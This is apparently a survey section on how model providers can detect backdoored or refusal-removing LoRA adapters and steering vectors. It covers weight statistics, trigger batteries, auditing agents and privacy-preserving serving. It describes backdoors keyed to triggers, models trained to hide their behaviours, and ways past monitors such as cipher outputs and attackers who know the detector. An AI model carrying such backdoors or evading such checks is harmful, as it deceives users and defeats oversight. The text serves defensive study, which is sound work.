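A provider that stores add-ons, or receives them with each request, can check an add-on by reading the numbers in its file, or by attaching it to the base model and looking at the answers to test inputs. Reading the file takes little compute, and the provider doesn't have to guess which inputs will trigger bad behaviour. Running the model shows the behaviour directly, but only on the inputs the provider tries.

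An add-on that just stops refusals is fairly easy to catch by running it, because the model will answer harmful test requests. Backdoors are harder to catch. A model with a backdoored adapter might write good code until a prompt mentions a certain project, and then write code that sends data to an attacker's server. The attacker may want to fool people who download the adapter, or to get it past the provider's tests. A test that never mentions the project will probably miss the backdoor, which is why most of the research on reading add-ons is about backdoored LoRA adapters.

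### Twenty numbers for each adapter

An adapter changes each matrix it touches by ΔW = BA. At rank r, that change splits into r separate directions, each with a strength given by its singular value. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used these strengths to look for backdoors. A backdoor is often a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so they expected it to concentrate the change in a few strong directions, while ordinary training would spread the change more evenly.

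Their detector reads the four matrices of the attention step, called the query, key, value and output projections, at one late layer of the model. For each matrix it takes the singular values σ₁ to σᵣ, from largest to smallest, and computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), known as the Frobenius norm
- the share of the largest, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
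- the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the j-th singular value; it is high when the strengths are even
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest

Here are the first four statistics for two invented adapters of rank 4. Their singular values have the same total, but in the second adapter most of that total is in one direction.

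| Singular values | Largest | Overall size | Share of the largest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Five statistics for each of four matrices make a signature of 20 numbers. The detector rescales each number by its average and spread in the training set, then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

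score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the rescaled signature, and w and b come from training. The detector flags an adapter if its score is above a threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per detector. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 backdoored.

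The score came from a narrow test. Every backdoor used one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the detectors were trained on examples of both. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 50, the true rate could be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The researchers assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector, and they describe its robustness to one who did as an open problem.

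### A different signal in May

Lelle (2026) got a similar perfect separation from a single number in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle's adapters turned Qwen2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack an AI system. The backdoored versions labeled an injection harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard.

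Each adapter changed 196 matrices. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. All 30 backdoored adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

The margin was thin, though. The four clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the lowest backdoored one was at 1.062. That gap is about a third of the spread among the clean adapters, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have fallen in the backdoored range.

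On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the method mostly stopped working. A randomly chosen backdoored adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The random seed of the training run affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The threshold set for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter of rank 32. A provider can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and keep a separate threshold for each rank, but it would need clean examples for every combination of base model and rank that it hosts.

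The two studies also disagree about which statistics best detect a backdoor. In the February study, the overall size of the change was the weakest of the five statistics, and the share of the largest singular value was among the better ones. Lelle found that size worked best and that most measures of concentration were little better than chance. Lelle also rejects the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction. This looks too strong, because entropy, another measure of concentration, did well in Lelle's own data when measured on the MLP matrices.

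A likely explanation is that the researchers looked at different parts of the adapters. Lelle's adapters changed the MLP as well as the attention step, and most of the signal was in the MLP, which the February detector doesn't examine. The backdoors also did different things. Each group may be right about its own adapters, in which case neither statistic reliably identifies backdoors in general.

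Another reason to doubt concentration as a warning sign is that harmless skills may also gather in a few directions, in which case a concentrated change may only mean that the adapter learned something simple. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* and *Watch the Weights* both report that the strongest directions of a weight change carry what the model has newly learned.

### A language model as the reader

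These detectors return a score and no explanation. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a method closer to human review. A script turned each weight change into one page of text, and a large language model, GPT-6 Astra, read the page and judged whether the change did anything suspicious.

A model picks its next token by comparing its final hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens whose vectors point in the same direction get high scores. The script likewise scores parts of the weight change against these vectors and lists the tokens that the change affects most, without running any text through the model.

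Bulut planted a backdoor in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. When a prompt contained a secret project name, the model wrote code that sent web requests to an address ending in .invalid instead of .test. The page can reveal this effect, but not the trigger. For one such model, a row showed that the change raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean models that Bulut trained for comparison had that row.

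GPT-6 Astra also got a short brief on what the training was meant to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the backdoor correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on those rows.

The brief is the most useful part of the design for a provider. A provider can't tell from the weights alone whether an adapter that changes web addresses is an attack or something a customer requested. When the brief allowed the change, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47. But Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, which makes sense for a company reviewing work it ordered from a supplier. A provider would usually have to get the brief from the user, who may be the attacker.

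All of these were full finetunes, in which training changes the model's own layers directly. The method flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The more informative of the page's two tables describes the MLP in the last layer, and it was empty because Bulut's adapters changed only the attention step. The other table listed a form of "invalid" for seven of the 48, but GPT-6 Astra still didn't flag them. Adapters that change the MLP might be easier to read this way, but Bulut didn't test any.

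Other backdoors were also harder to find, even in full finetunes. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47 main backdoors, but with more false alarms (26 of 320). Most of the success in detecting backdoors seems to come from turning the weights into readable text.

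### Comparing the outputs instead

Bulut's other test needed very little computing. The base model and the modified model each read six ordinary coding tasks with correct answers. At each position in an answer, a script compared the two models' probabilities for the next token and recorded the tokens that the modified model made at least twice as likely. GPT-6 Astra then read a list of the changes that recurred in at least three tasks, and flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones.

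None of the six tasks contained the trigger, and without it the backdoored models almost never wrote the wrong address. But training had still slightly raised the probability of "invalid" on these tasks. The increase was too small to change the written answers, but it showed up in the comparison. A provider that looks only at finished answers would miss it.

The tasks have to resemble those in which the backdoor acts. Bulut's tasks were all requests for web code, which the backdoor also targeted. For an adapter uploaded as a general assistant, the provider might need examples from dozens of subjects.

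### Why 100% and 0% can both be right

The table puts the adapter results side by side. The first row adds up the three base models.

| Study | What the check uses | Known backdoors to learn from | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 20 statistics of the weight change | 100 for each base model, with the same two triggers as in the test | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
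| Lelle, 1.5B model | Spread of the sizes of 196 changes | The threshold comes from the same 34 adapters | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Bulut, weights | One page of affected tokens | None given to the reader | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Bulut, outputs | Changed probabilities on six tasks | None given to the reader | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The February detector had an easier task than GPT-6 Astra. It was trained on labelled examples and tested on more adapters of the same kind, so it only had to find some statistical difference between the two labelled groups, without working out what an adapter did. GPT-6 Astra had no labelled examples and had to name a suspicious change from a page that was half empty for these adapters.

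In practice, a provider is closer to Bulut's position. It can make its own backdoored adapters and train a detector on them, but the next attacker may choose a different trigger, effect or set of matrices. None of these studies tested the February detector on Bulut's adapters, or the reverse. That test would be more informative than another perfect score on familiar backdoors.

None of the results in the table come from tests against an attacker who knew the detection method. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed there was no such attacker, Bulut didn't test one, and Lelle made the backdoored adapters by ordinary data poisoning. A provider that publishes how it screens uploads is therefore likely to see lower detection rates than these.

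The 20-number signature doesn't apply to steering vectors, because a single vector has no set of singular values to compare. As a quick screen, a provider can instead compute the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. It could also score the vector against the vocabulary, as Bulut's script does. A secret trigger is probably harder to hide in a steering vector than in an adapter, since the server adds the same numbers whatever the user types, but none of these studies tested that.

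### Batteries of test inputs

A more traditional way to look for a backdoor is to try many possible triggers. Lelle put 21 openings in front of known prompt injections and counted how often the filter let the injections through. With a clean adapter, the filter let almost none through, whatever the opening. For each adapter, Lelle computed the average pass rate over all the openings and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap means one opening works much better than the others, as a trigger would.

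The battery caught all 30 backdoored adapters even without the exact trigger, because the backdoor had spread to similar phrases. A model trained to react to one RFC citation reacted to nearly any RFC citation, and the battery still contained five such citations. When Lelle removed those too, the two measures caught 25 and 26 of the 30, with no false alarms among the four clean adapters. The gap measure also worked on the 7B model with the threshold from the 1.5B model, which the weight statistic could not do.

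These results depend on a lucky guess about the trigger. In another experiment, the trigger was a made-up administrator's override, and the backdoor did not spread to any other category of opening in the battery. The gap measure therefore failed entirely when the battery lacked that phrase. On a Llama model, the backdoor became tied to the word "per" instead of "RFC". A provider can fill its battery with common patterns, but it can't list every phrase an attacker might pick.

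Ordinary quality tests don't help here. Lelle's backdoored adapters classified about 95% of normal test prompts correctly, the same as the clean ones.

A provider can sometimes learn what training taught a model by asking it. While building AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods, Anthropic found that the models often readily disclosed those behaviours when asked directly. The researchers then had to train the models not to disclose them, which suggests that asking is worthwhile but that a denial is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

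### What providers test now

Commercial fine-tuning services test models before customers can use them. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the failures in any category exceed its threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft checks the training data first and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

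These tests examine the model's behaviour, so they apply whether the customer's changes are in an adapter or in the full weights. They should catch an add-on that plainly removes refusals, but they depend on the test questions, and a standard set is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

Coverage is also shrinking, at least at OpenAI. The same guide says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, though existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. A provider that hosts other organisations' models may not test them at all. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* says the company has evaluated the models Azure sells directly, but not others on the platform, such as open models from Hugging Face.

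Customers have complained about errors in these tests. In October 2025, a user reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had failed, although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings and seed had passed. The reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user said that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe although its public moderation tool flagged nothing in it. Forum posts can't show how common such errors are, but customers affected by a false alarm may have no way to find out what went wrong.

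Some inconsistency in safety scores may be unavoidable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) began as a comparison of safety measures and became a study of whether the scores repeat. The researchers tested 150 checkpoints from two base models, varying details that should not matter, such as the random seed and how answers were sampled. They found that fine-tuning made the evaluations less consistent. A provider therefore learns little from a single test that puts an add-on just under its threshold.

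Thresholds also need to account for how add-ons interact with prompts. The trait vectors Li and colleagues tested often did more harm when the prompt also contained a simple jailbreak. A sensible set of tests would therefore include a few well-known attacks, each run at every strength and sign the provider allows for the vector.

### Auditing agents

A human auditor who saw strange training examples would write new questions about them, which a fixed set of tests doesn't allow. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave that job to an AI agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the models before and after fine-tuning, run Python code and adapt a safety benchmark to what it found. It then gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

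The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks from the literature and five harmless fine-tunes, with 20 independent audits of each. The attacks were hard to spot because each training example looked harmless to a content filter. In one attack, the training data taught the model to communicate in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from the examples, used it to ask a harmful question, and decoded the harmful answer. The original model couldn't understand the encoded question.

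With every tool available, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful models, at a threshold that flagged 1% of the audits of harmless ones. The 1% is a very rough estimate because it represents one audit out of 100, and those 100 audits covered only five models.

Much of the success came from the training data. The table gives the detection rate at the same 1% false-alarm rate with different tools.

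| What the agent could use | Harmful audits flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and a benchmark adapted to them | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

A provider that trains an adapter has the data and can try the options at the bottom of this table. When a user supplies a finished private adapter or steering vector, the provider has only the options in the top two rows, unless the user agrees to send the data used to make it and the provider believes that the data is genuine.

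Some of the errors on harmless models reflected a real loss of safety. Ordinary fine-tuning had weakened those models, and the agent found requests that they should have refused. Egler and colleagues point out that a capable auditor can jailbreak even a benign model, which makes it hard to distinguish an innocent loss of safety from an attack. A provider might reasonably want to block both, but would accuse only the attacker of misconduct.

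Unlike the studies of weights, this study included attempts to fool the detector. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better at this reasoning.

A concurrent study that Bulut describes suggests that newer models still haven't solved the problem of clearing harmless files. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect each model's weights and run it. Of 114 models in which researchers had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one but gave no verdict on the other 102, so a provider would still have to determine whether those were safe.

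### False alarms among 100,000 add-ons

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if harmful add-ons are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 100,000 add-ons, 100 of them harmful, and its check has the rates from Bulut's weight-reading test: it catches 85% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest. It would flag 85 harmful add-ons and about 2,200 harmless ones. The rates are only illustrative, because they come from full finetunes of a small model and the same check found no backdoored adapters.

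| | Add-ons | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | about 2,200 | about 97,700 |

The provider would have about 2,280 flagged add-ons, and only 85 of them would be harmful. The general formula for the share of flagged add-ons that are harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of all add-ons that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it gives 3.7%, or one in 27. Deleting everything that the check flags would punish 26 innocent users for each guilty one. For half of the flagged add-ons to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, or one in 1,200. None of the adapter studies above had anywhere near enough clean adapters to measure a rate that low.

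Running a second, different check on the flagged add-ons would reduce the number that people need to review. Bulut's output comparison caught 41 of 48 backdoored adapters and flagged one of 48 clean ones. If its errors were independent of the first check's, about 73 harmful and 46 harmless add-ons would remain flagged, few enough for people to review. However, about 27 of the 100 harmful add-ons would now get through.

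It is optimistic to assume that different checks make independent errors, and repeating the same check does not provide that independence. When Bulut had GPT-6 Astra review the seven wrongly flagged clean models again under a different brief, it flagged five of them again. The fault was mostly in what the page showed, so rereading the page would not remove it.

### What it costs to test a million

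If every user has an add-on, the provider may have a million to test. These rough estimates of the testing required are based on the studies above and assume that a typical safety benchmark has 330 requests.

| Check | For one add-on | For a million |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic of the weights | Under a second on one processor core | Under 12 days on one core |
| Language model reading a one-page summary | About 8,800 tokens | 8.8 billion tokens |
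| Safety benchmark | 330 answers, plus judging | 330 million answers, plus judging |
| Auditing agent with training data and questions | About $1 | About $1 million |

Egler and colleagues estimate that the agent costs $1 per audit, less than 1% of the average $120 price of a fine-tuning job. This estimate is for the version that caught 20.3% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The version with all tools costs more. Another version, in which a supervising agent reviews ten separate audits, caught 49.4% with no false alarms and would presumably cost at least $10 each time.

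Personal add-ons can also be much cheaper to make than those fine-tuning jobs. A $1 audit could cost more than the add-on, and a provider that retrains everyone's add-on each week would have to pay for 52 audits per add-on each year.

The obvious compromise is to run the quick checks on every add-on and the slow ones on those that a quick check flags, those that many people use, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is worth the extra time because only it lets the provider estimate how much the quick checks miss.

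### Testing add-ons in combination

A passing result applies to one add-on on one base model. Serving software can apply several at once, and then the model behaves as though a matrix were

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

When two adapters that were tested separately run together, each acts on hidden states that the other has changed, which neither test covered. Two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses a request whenever its hidden state reaches 1.0 along the refusal direction, and that a harmful request brings it to 1.6. One user's vector for a friendlier tone and another vector for shorter answers each lower this value by 0.4. Either vector alone leaves it at 1.2, so the model still refuses, but both together bring it down to 0.8, and the model answers.

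Backdoors can also spread when people reuse and share adapters, according to 2025 work by Liu and colleagues, cited by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Someone who merges a downloaded adapter into their own may pass on a backdoor without knowing it, and a provider that has approved both originals can't assume that the merged file is safe.

A provider hosting a million add-ons can't test every combination in advance, because there are about 500 billion pairs alone. It can instead test a combination when a user first requests it, or allow only one add-on per request.

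Merging an adapter permanently into the base model's matrices also makes its weights harder to read. The small A and B files are gone, and Lelle lists this as a case where weight inspection may be unavailable. A provider that still has the original base weights can subtract them to recover the total change. If two adapters were merged in, though, the subtraction gives only their sum, and a signature computed from that sum may match neither of the adapters the provider tested.

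## What can a provider check if the add-on is hidden from it?

All the checks described so far require the provider to have the add-on's file or be able to run it on chosen inputs. If a user keeps the file on their own computer, the provider can do neither and can check only what still passes through its own machines.

### Why a user might hide an add-on

An add-on made from someone's records can reveal those records. LoRA training leaves the base model fixed. As *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out, the two thin matrices therefore have to hold whatever is new in the data, such as a company's secrets, login details or transactions. Sui and colleagues recommend access controls even for their user codes, which have only eight numbers and therefore far less to protect. The leak can also reach other people, because some personalisation systems build a new user's adapter from those of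 similar users. Park, Kim and Moon criticise this practice as a privacy risk in *PRISP* (2026).

Researchers usually measure such leaks with a membership test, in which an attacker has a record and tries to tell whether the add-on's maker trained on it. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tried fifteen such tests on LoRA adapters. One simple version compares how well two models predict the record x:

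score(x) = loss of the base model on x − loss of the adapted model on x

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts each token on average, so a high score means that training made the record more predictable. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen one that wasn't used in training, and guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2 adapters, the researchers reported an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions, 0.765 on news and 0.721 on chat. These results are well above chance, but a high score is far from proof that a particular record was used in training. Using the base model for comparison made the tests stronger, and anyone can do that when the base model is open-weight.

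*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LoRA and learned prefixes mostly leaked less about their training data than full fine-tuning did. However, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that LoRA did not prevent memorisation after 20 passes through the data, in a test that extracts personal identifiers. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) measured a small leak for soft prompts, with an AUC of 0.561 on one task.

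A steering vector can reveal details of a single example, even though it is an average over many. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*. They planted a pair of invented words in one of the examples used to make a vector, with one word in the question and the other in the answer. Then they gave the steered model a prompt with the first word and counted how often the second appeared in 100 outputs. From the text alone, they could tell which of two possible answer words they had planted, with error rates between 0.5% and 4% on two 7-billion-parameter models. Invented words are easier to spot than ordinary personal details, so these figures are probably near the worst case.

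Their defence limits the length of each example's contribution and adds random noise to the average. On Llama 2, the false-positive rate rose from 4% to 10% and the rate of missed words from 1.8% to 19%, with little loss in the quality of steering. The formal guarantee is a number ε. Changing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With n examples, the required noise has the standard deviation

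σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε)

The researchers used a σ of 0.02, which with 1,000 examples gave an ε of 0.4 for each layer and 2 in total for the five layers they steered. A personal vector may be built from only 50 examples. With δ set by the researchers' rule, the same formula would then give an ε of about 6.8 per layer and 34 in total, which guarantees almost no privacy. All 50 examples would also concern the same person, so hiding any one of them would not hide the person.

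### Symbiosis: the provider runs only the base layers

A user can avoid handing over the file by having the provider run only the base layers. The provider computes W₀x for each hidden state x, and the user's machine adds B(Ax). In *Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the user's machine also carries out the steps that use no large matrix, such as comparing tokens in attention, and calls the provider each time it reaches a base matrix. The provider handles each call in a batch with other users' hidden states.

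This takes a lot of network traffic. Llama 2 7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so a token needs 224 exchanges if each matrix has its own. By a rough count, that would send about 5 MB per token. A delay of one millisecond per exchange would add 0.22 seconds per token. Gupta and colleagues found the speed acceptable in a test over a network.

The provider might be able to reconstruct the adapter even if the user never shares the file. It knows x and W₀x, and it may be able to work out the adapted result from the input to the next base matrix. Subtracting W₀x from that result leaves BAx, the adapter's contribution. Because BAx is linear in x, 4,096 linearly independent inputs are enough to determine all of BA for a matrix with 4,096 columns, and a few long conversations could supply them.

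A working copy may take much less. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse situation, in which a service provider owns the adapter and a customer supplies the training data. From the hidden states for 32 examples, the customer could fit a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs in a sentiment task. A copy fitted from output scores alone agreed on about 94%. That is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because a model the customer trained without seeing any scores agreed up to 92.2% of the time on the three easier tasks. The scores helped more on the hardest task, where agreement was 83–93% with them and at most 72% without. The base model, RoBERTa-large, only had to choose a label, so copying a chat adapter would probably take more data.

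Symbiosis therefore lets the user add noise n to the hidden state before sending it, and remove the noise's effect afterwards:

W₀(x + n) − W₀n = W₀x

With single numbers, if W₀ is 3, x is 2 and n is 5, the provider receives 7 and returns 21. The user subtracts 15 and gets exactly the correct answer, 6. The noise hardly slowed the system.

The weak point is that the provider has seen n, because it computes W₀n in advance. Gupta and colleagues reply that the user can choose different noise for different layers, and that even with two values there are too many combinations to guess. This isn't convincing, because if a wrong guess leaves numbers that don't look like a hidden state, the provider can test each matrix separately, which takes at most 448 tries instead of 2²²⁴. The researchers measured speed and did not try to recover an adapter through the noise. If the base model has open weights,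 the user can avoid the problem by computing W₀n elsewhere and never showing n to the provider.

### CoSteer: a small model at home shifts the large model's scores

*CoSteer* (2026) moves personalization to the end of the calculation. A small language model on the user's device reads the user's private profile and history, while the large model receives only the plain query.

For each token, the large model sends back its output scores, meaning its probabilities for every possible next token. The small model predicts the same token twice, once with the private context and once without. The difference shows which words the context makes more likely, and the device adds it to the large model's scores. In the simplest version, for each candidate token a,

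log p(a) = log p_large(a) + k [log p_small(a, with context) − log p_small(a, without)] + constant

where k sets the strength. The device picks a token from the result and sends it to the provider, which computes the next scores.

Suppose the large model gives "film" a probability of 0.6 and "movie" 0.4. The small model gives each word 0.5 without context, but 0.2 and 0.8 when it sees the user's history. With k = 1, "film" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.24 and "movie" gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, "movie" has a probability of about 0.73.

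On one writing benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8.00 out of 10 without personal context, 8.44 with CoSteer and 8.62 when it received the context directly. With a pair of Llama models, CoSteer lowered the overall score from 7.69 to 7.29. CoSteer needs one network exchange per token, far fewer than Symbiosis. In one variant, steering stops for the rest of the response once the large model's confidence stays high for several tokens in a row.

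### What the provider still sees

| | Account, volume and timing | Prompt | Hidden states | Output scores | Finished text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiosis without noise | Yes | Can usually be rebuilt | Yes | If it runs the last matrix | Can usually be rebuilt |
| Symbiosis with effective noise | Yes | No | Only with noise added | Only with noise added | No |
| CoSteer | Yes | Yes, without the private context | Yes | Yes, before the shift | Yes, token by token |
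| Everything on the user's machine | No | No | No | No | No |

In the first row, the provider can rebuild the text because a token's hidden state starts as an entry in the model's token table, which the provider can look up. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies the harder problem of recovering prompts from states that machines exchange later in the calculation.

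The table also shows a conflict between privacy and oversight. Noise that stops the provider from copying the adapter also stops it from seeing what the user is doing with the base model. The provider can still suspend an account for suspicious volume or an unpaid bill, but it has no evidence about content.

### Checking what the model does

If the provider can read the text, it can run an output classifier, a separate model that judges whether a prompt and answer are harmful. If it can read hidden states, it can use an activation monitor. A simple monitor multiplies each value in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Both methods check what the model is doing, so the provider doesn't need to know whether an add-on is responsible, or which one. For example, one classifier can catch a harmful answer whether it came from a jailbreak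 prompt or an adapter that removes refusals.

CoSteer suits this kind of check well. The provider receives the answer as it grows, so it can stop sending scores partway through. It can also compare the device's choices with its own scores. If the large model gave "I'm sorry" a probability of 95% and the device chose "Sure", something on the device probably overrode a refusal. Unusual choices elsewhere in the answer are weaker evidence, since a preference for slang would produce them too.

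Hidden add-ons make activation monitors less reliable. A provider normally sets a monitor's threshold using the unmodified model. Even a harmless steering vector changes the hidden states and therefore the monitor's score, and the provider can't correct for a vector it has never seen. CoSteer avoids this problem because the shift happens after the large model's last layer.

Output classifiers also miss some harmful outputs. One of the fine-tuning attacks in Egler and colleagues' audits made a model answer in a cipher, which a classifier trained on plain text would probably miss. Harm may also depend on facts outside the conversation, such as when code is dangerous only on a particular server.

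A provider can sometimes infer what a hidden add-on is for from the adapted model's answers. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on data from five subject areas, such as medicine and code, and asked each adapted model 200 neutral questions. Using only the answers, a classifier named the right subject 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test used adapters trained on datasets the classifier had not seen. Using statistics of the adapters' weights instead of the answers gave 42% accuracy. Because there were only 18 datasets, the true accuracy from answers could be between about 42% and 86%. To use this method, the provider would need the user to run the 200 questions through the hidden add-on.

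An add-on's answers can also reveal a user's individual preferences. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recovered private information from an AI agent's visible choices, without access to its stored records. Users who hide an add-on but show the provider its answers therefore keep less private than they may think.

### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

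The base model might detect a steering vector that the provider can't see. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report whether someone had added a vector to their hidden states, and which concept it stood for. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others.

Before training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 7.9% of the vectors. Afterwards it detected 95.5% and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms on inputs without a vector. Results for other models varied widely and were as low as 43.3% for Llama 3 8B. In a separate test of where in the prompt to add the vector, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms 4 to 6% of the time.

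The trained models detected steering vectors that pointed in roughly the same directions as those in training, but missed nearly all others. A provider therefore could not conclude that nobody was steering a model just because the model didn't report it.

The training also made the models less safe. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With a vector meant to produce compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested. Detecting the vector did not help the model resist it. The researchers attribute part of the increase in compliance to fine-tuning itself, which is known to weaken refusals. Gemma 2 9B also lost general ability, with its score on school-level maths falling from 82.8% to 13.0%.

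A model's report that it is being steered is of limited use to a provider. It doesn't show whether the steering is harmful, and many services use personalised vectors legitimately. The model also gives the report as text, so if the user's machine produces the final text, as in Symbiosis, the user sees the report but the provider may not.

### Proving that a hidden add-on passed a test

Ideally, a user could prove that an add-on had passed the provider's safety test without revealing the add-on. One way is to use secure hardware, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read. The user sends the encrypted add-on to it, and the provider's test runs inside. The hardware releases only the verdict, a fingerprint of the add-on file and a signed statement of which software it ran. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang,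 2026), both sides have to trust the hardware's integrity, the signed statement and the accuracy of the account of what the hardware's memory accesses reveal.

Another way is multi-party computation, in which two machines calculate on random-looking shares of the data and neither sees the whole. Xie and colleagues used it to train an adapter while hiding the adapter from the customer and the data from the provider. Accuracy came within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training, and on one task the method was 3.5 times faster than the best earlier protocol. They tested it on RoBERTa-large, which is much smaller than current chat models. Their guarantee also assumes that both sides follow the protocol, which a provider worried about a dishonest user can't rely on.

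A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider check a hidden adapter's test answers without secure hardware. The user publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the adapter, then proves that a file with this fingerprint, attached to the base model, gives a particular set of answers to the test. The proof reveals nothing else about the file.

The proof is difficult because it has to cover so much calculation. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 7 billion multiplications per token, so 330 test answers of 200 tokens each require about 460 trillion. If the provider ran the base layers openly, the user would have to prove only the adapter's part, which is about 1,700 times smaller for an 8.4 MB adapter. But the provider would then see the adapter's inputs and outputs. As in Symbiosis without noise, it could use them to reconstruct the adapter that the proof was supposed to hide.

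Even a perfect proof covers only the questions in the test, so an adapter with a backdoor would pass if none of those questions contained the trigger. The user has to see the questions to produce the proof, so the provider should choose them after the user has published the fingerprint. Otherwise the user could train an adapter to behave well on exactly those questions.

The proof also doesn't show that the user later runs the same add-on, at the same strength and without other add-ons. A Symbiosis user could pass the test with one adapter and load another the next day. To prevent this, the provider would need to require a new proof with every request or serve the add-on only inside secure hardware that checks the add-on's fingerprint each time. The hardware runs ordinary code, so it should take much less computation than a proof for every answer. It could also run an output classifier on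 each answer and send the provider only alarms.

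## Can a provider limit what any add-on can do?

Tests and proofs cover one add-on at a time. A provider can also set limits that apply to every add-on, whatever its purpose. It can edit steering vectors before using them, let users choose only among changes it has designed, or change the base model so that it contains less for add-ons to bring out.

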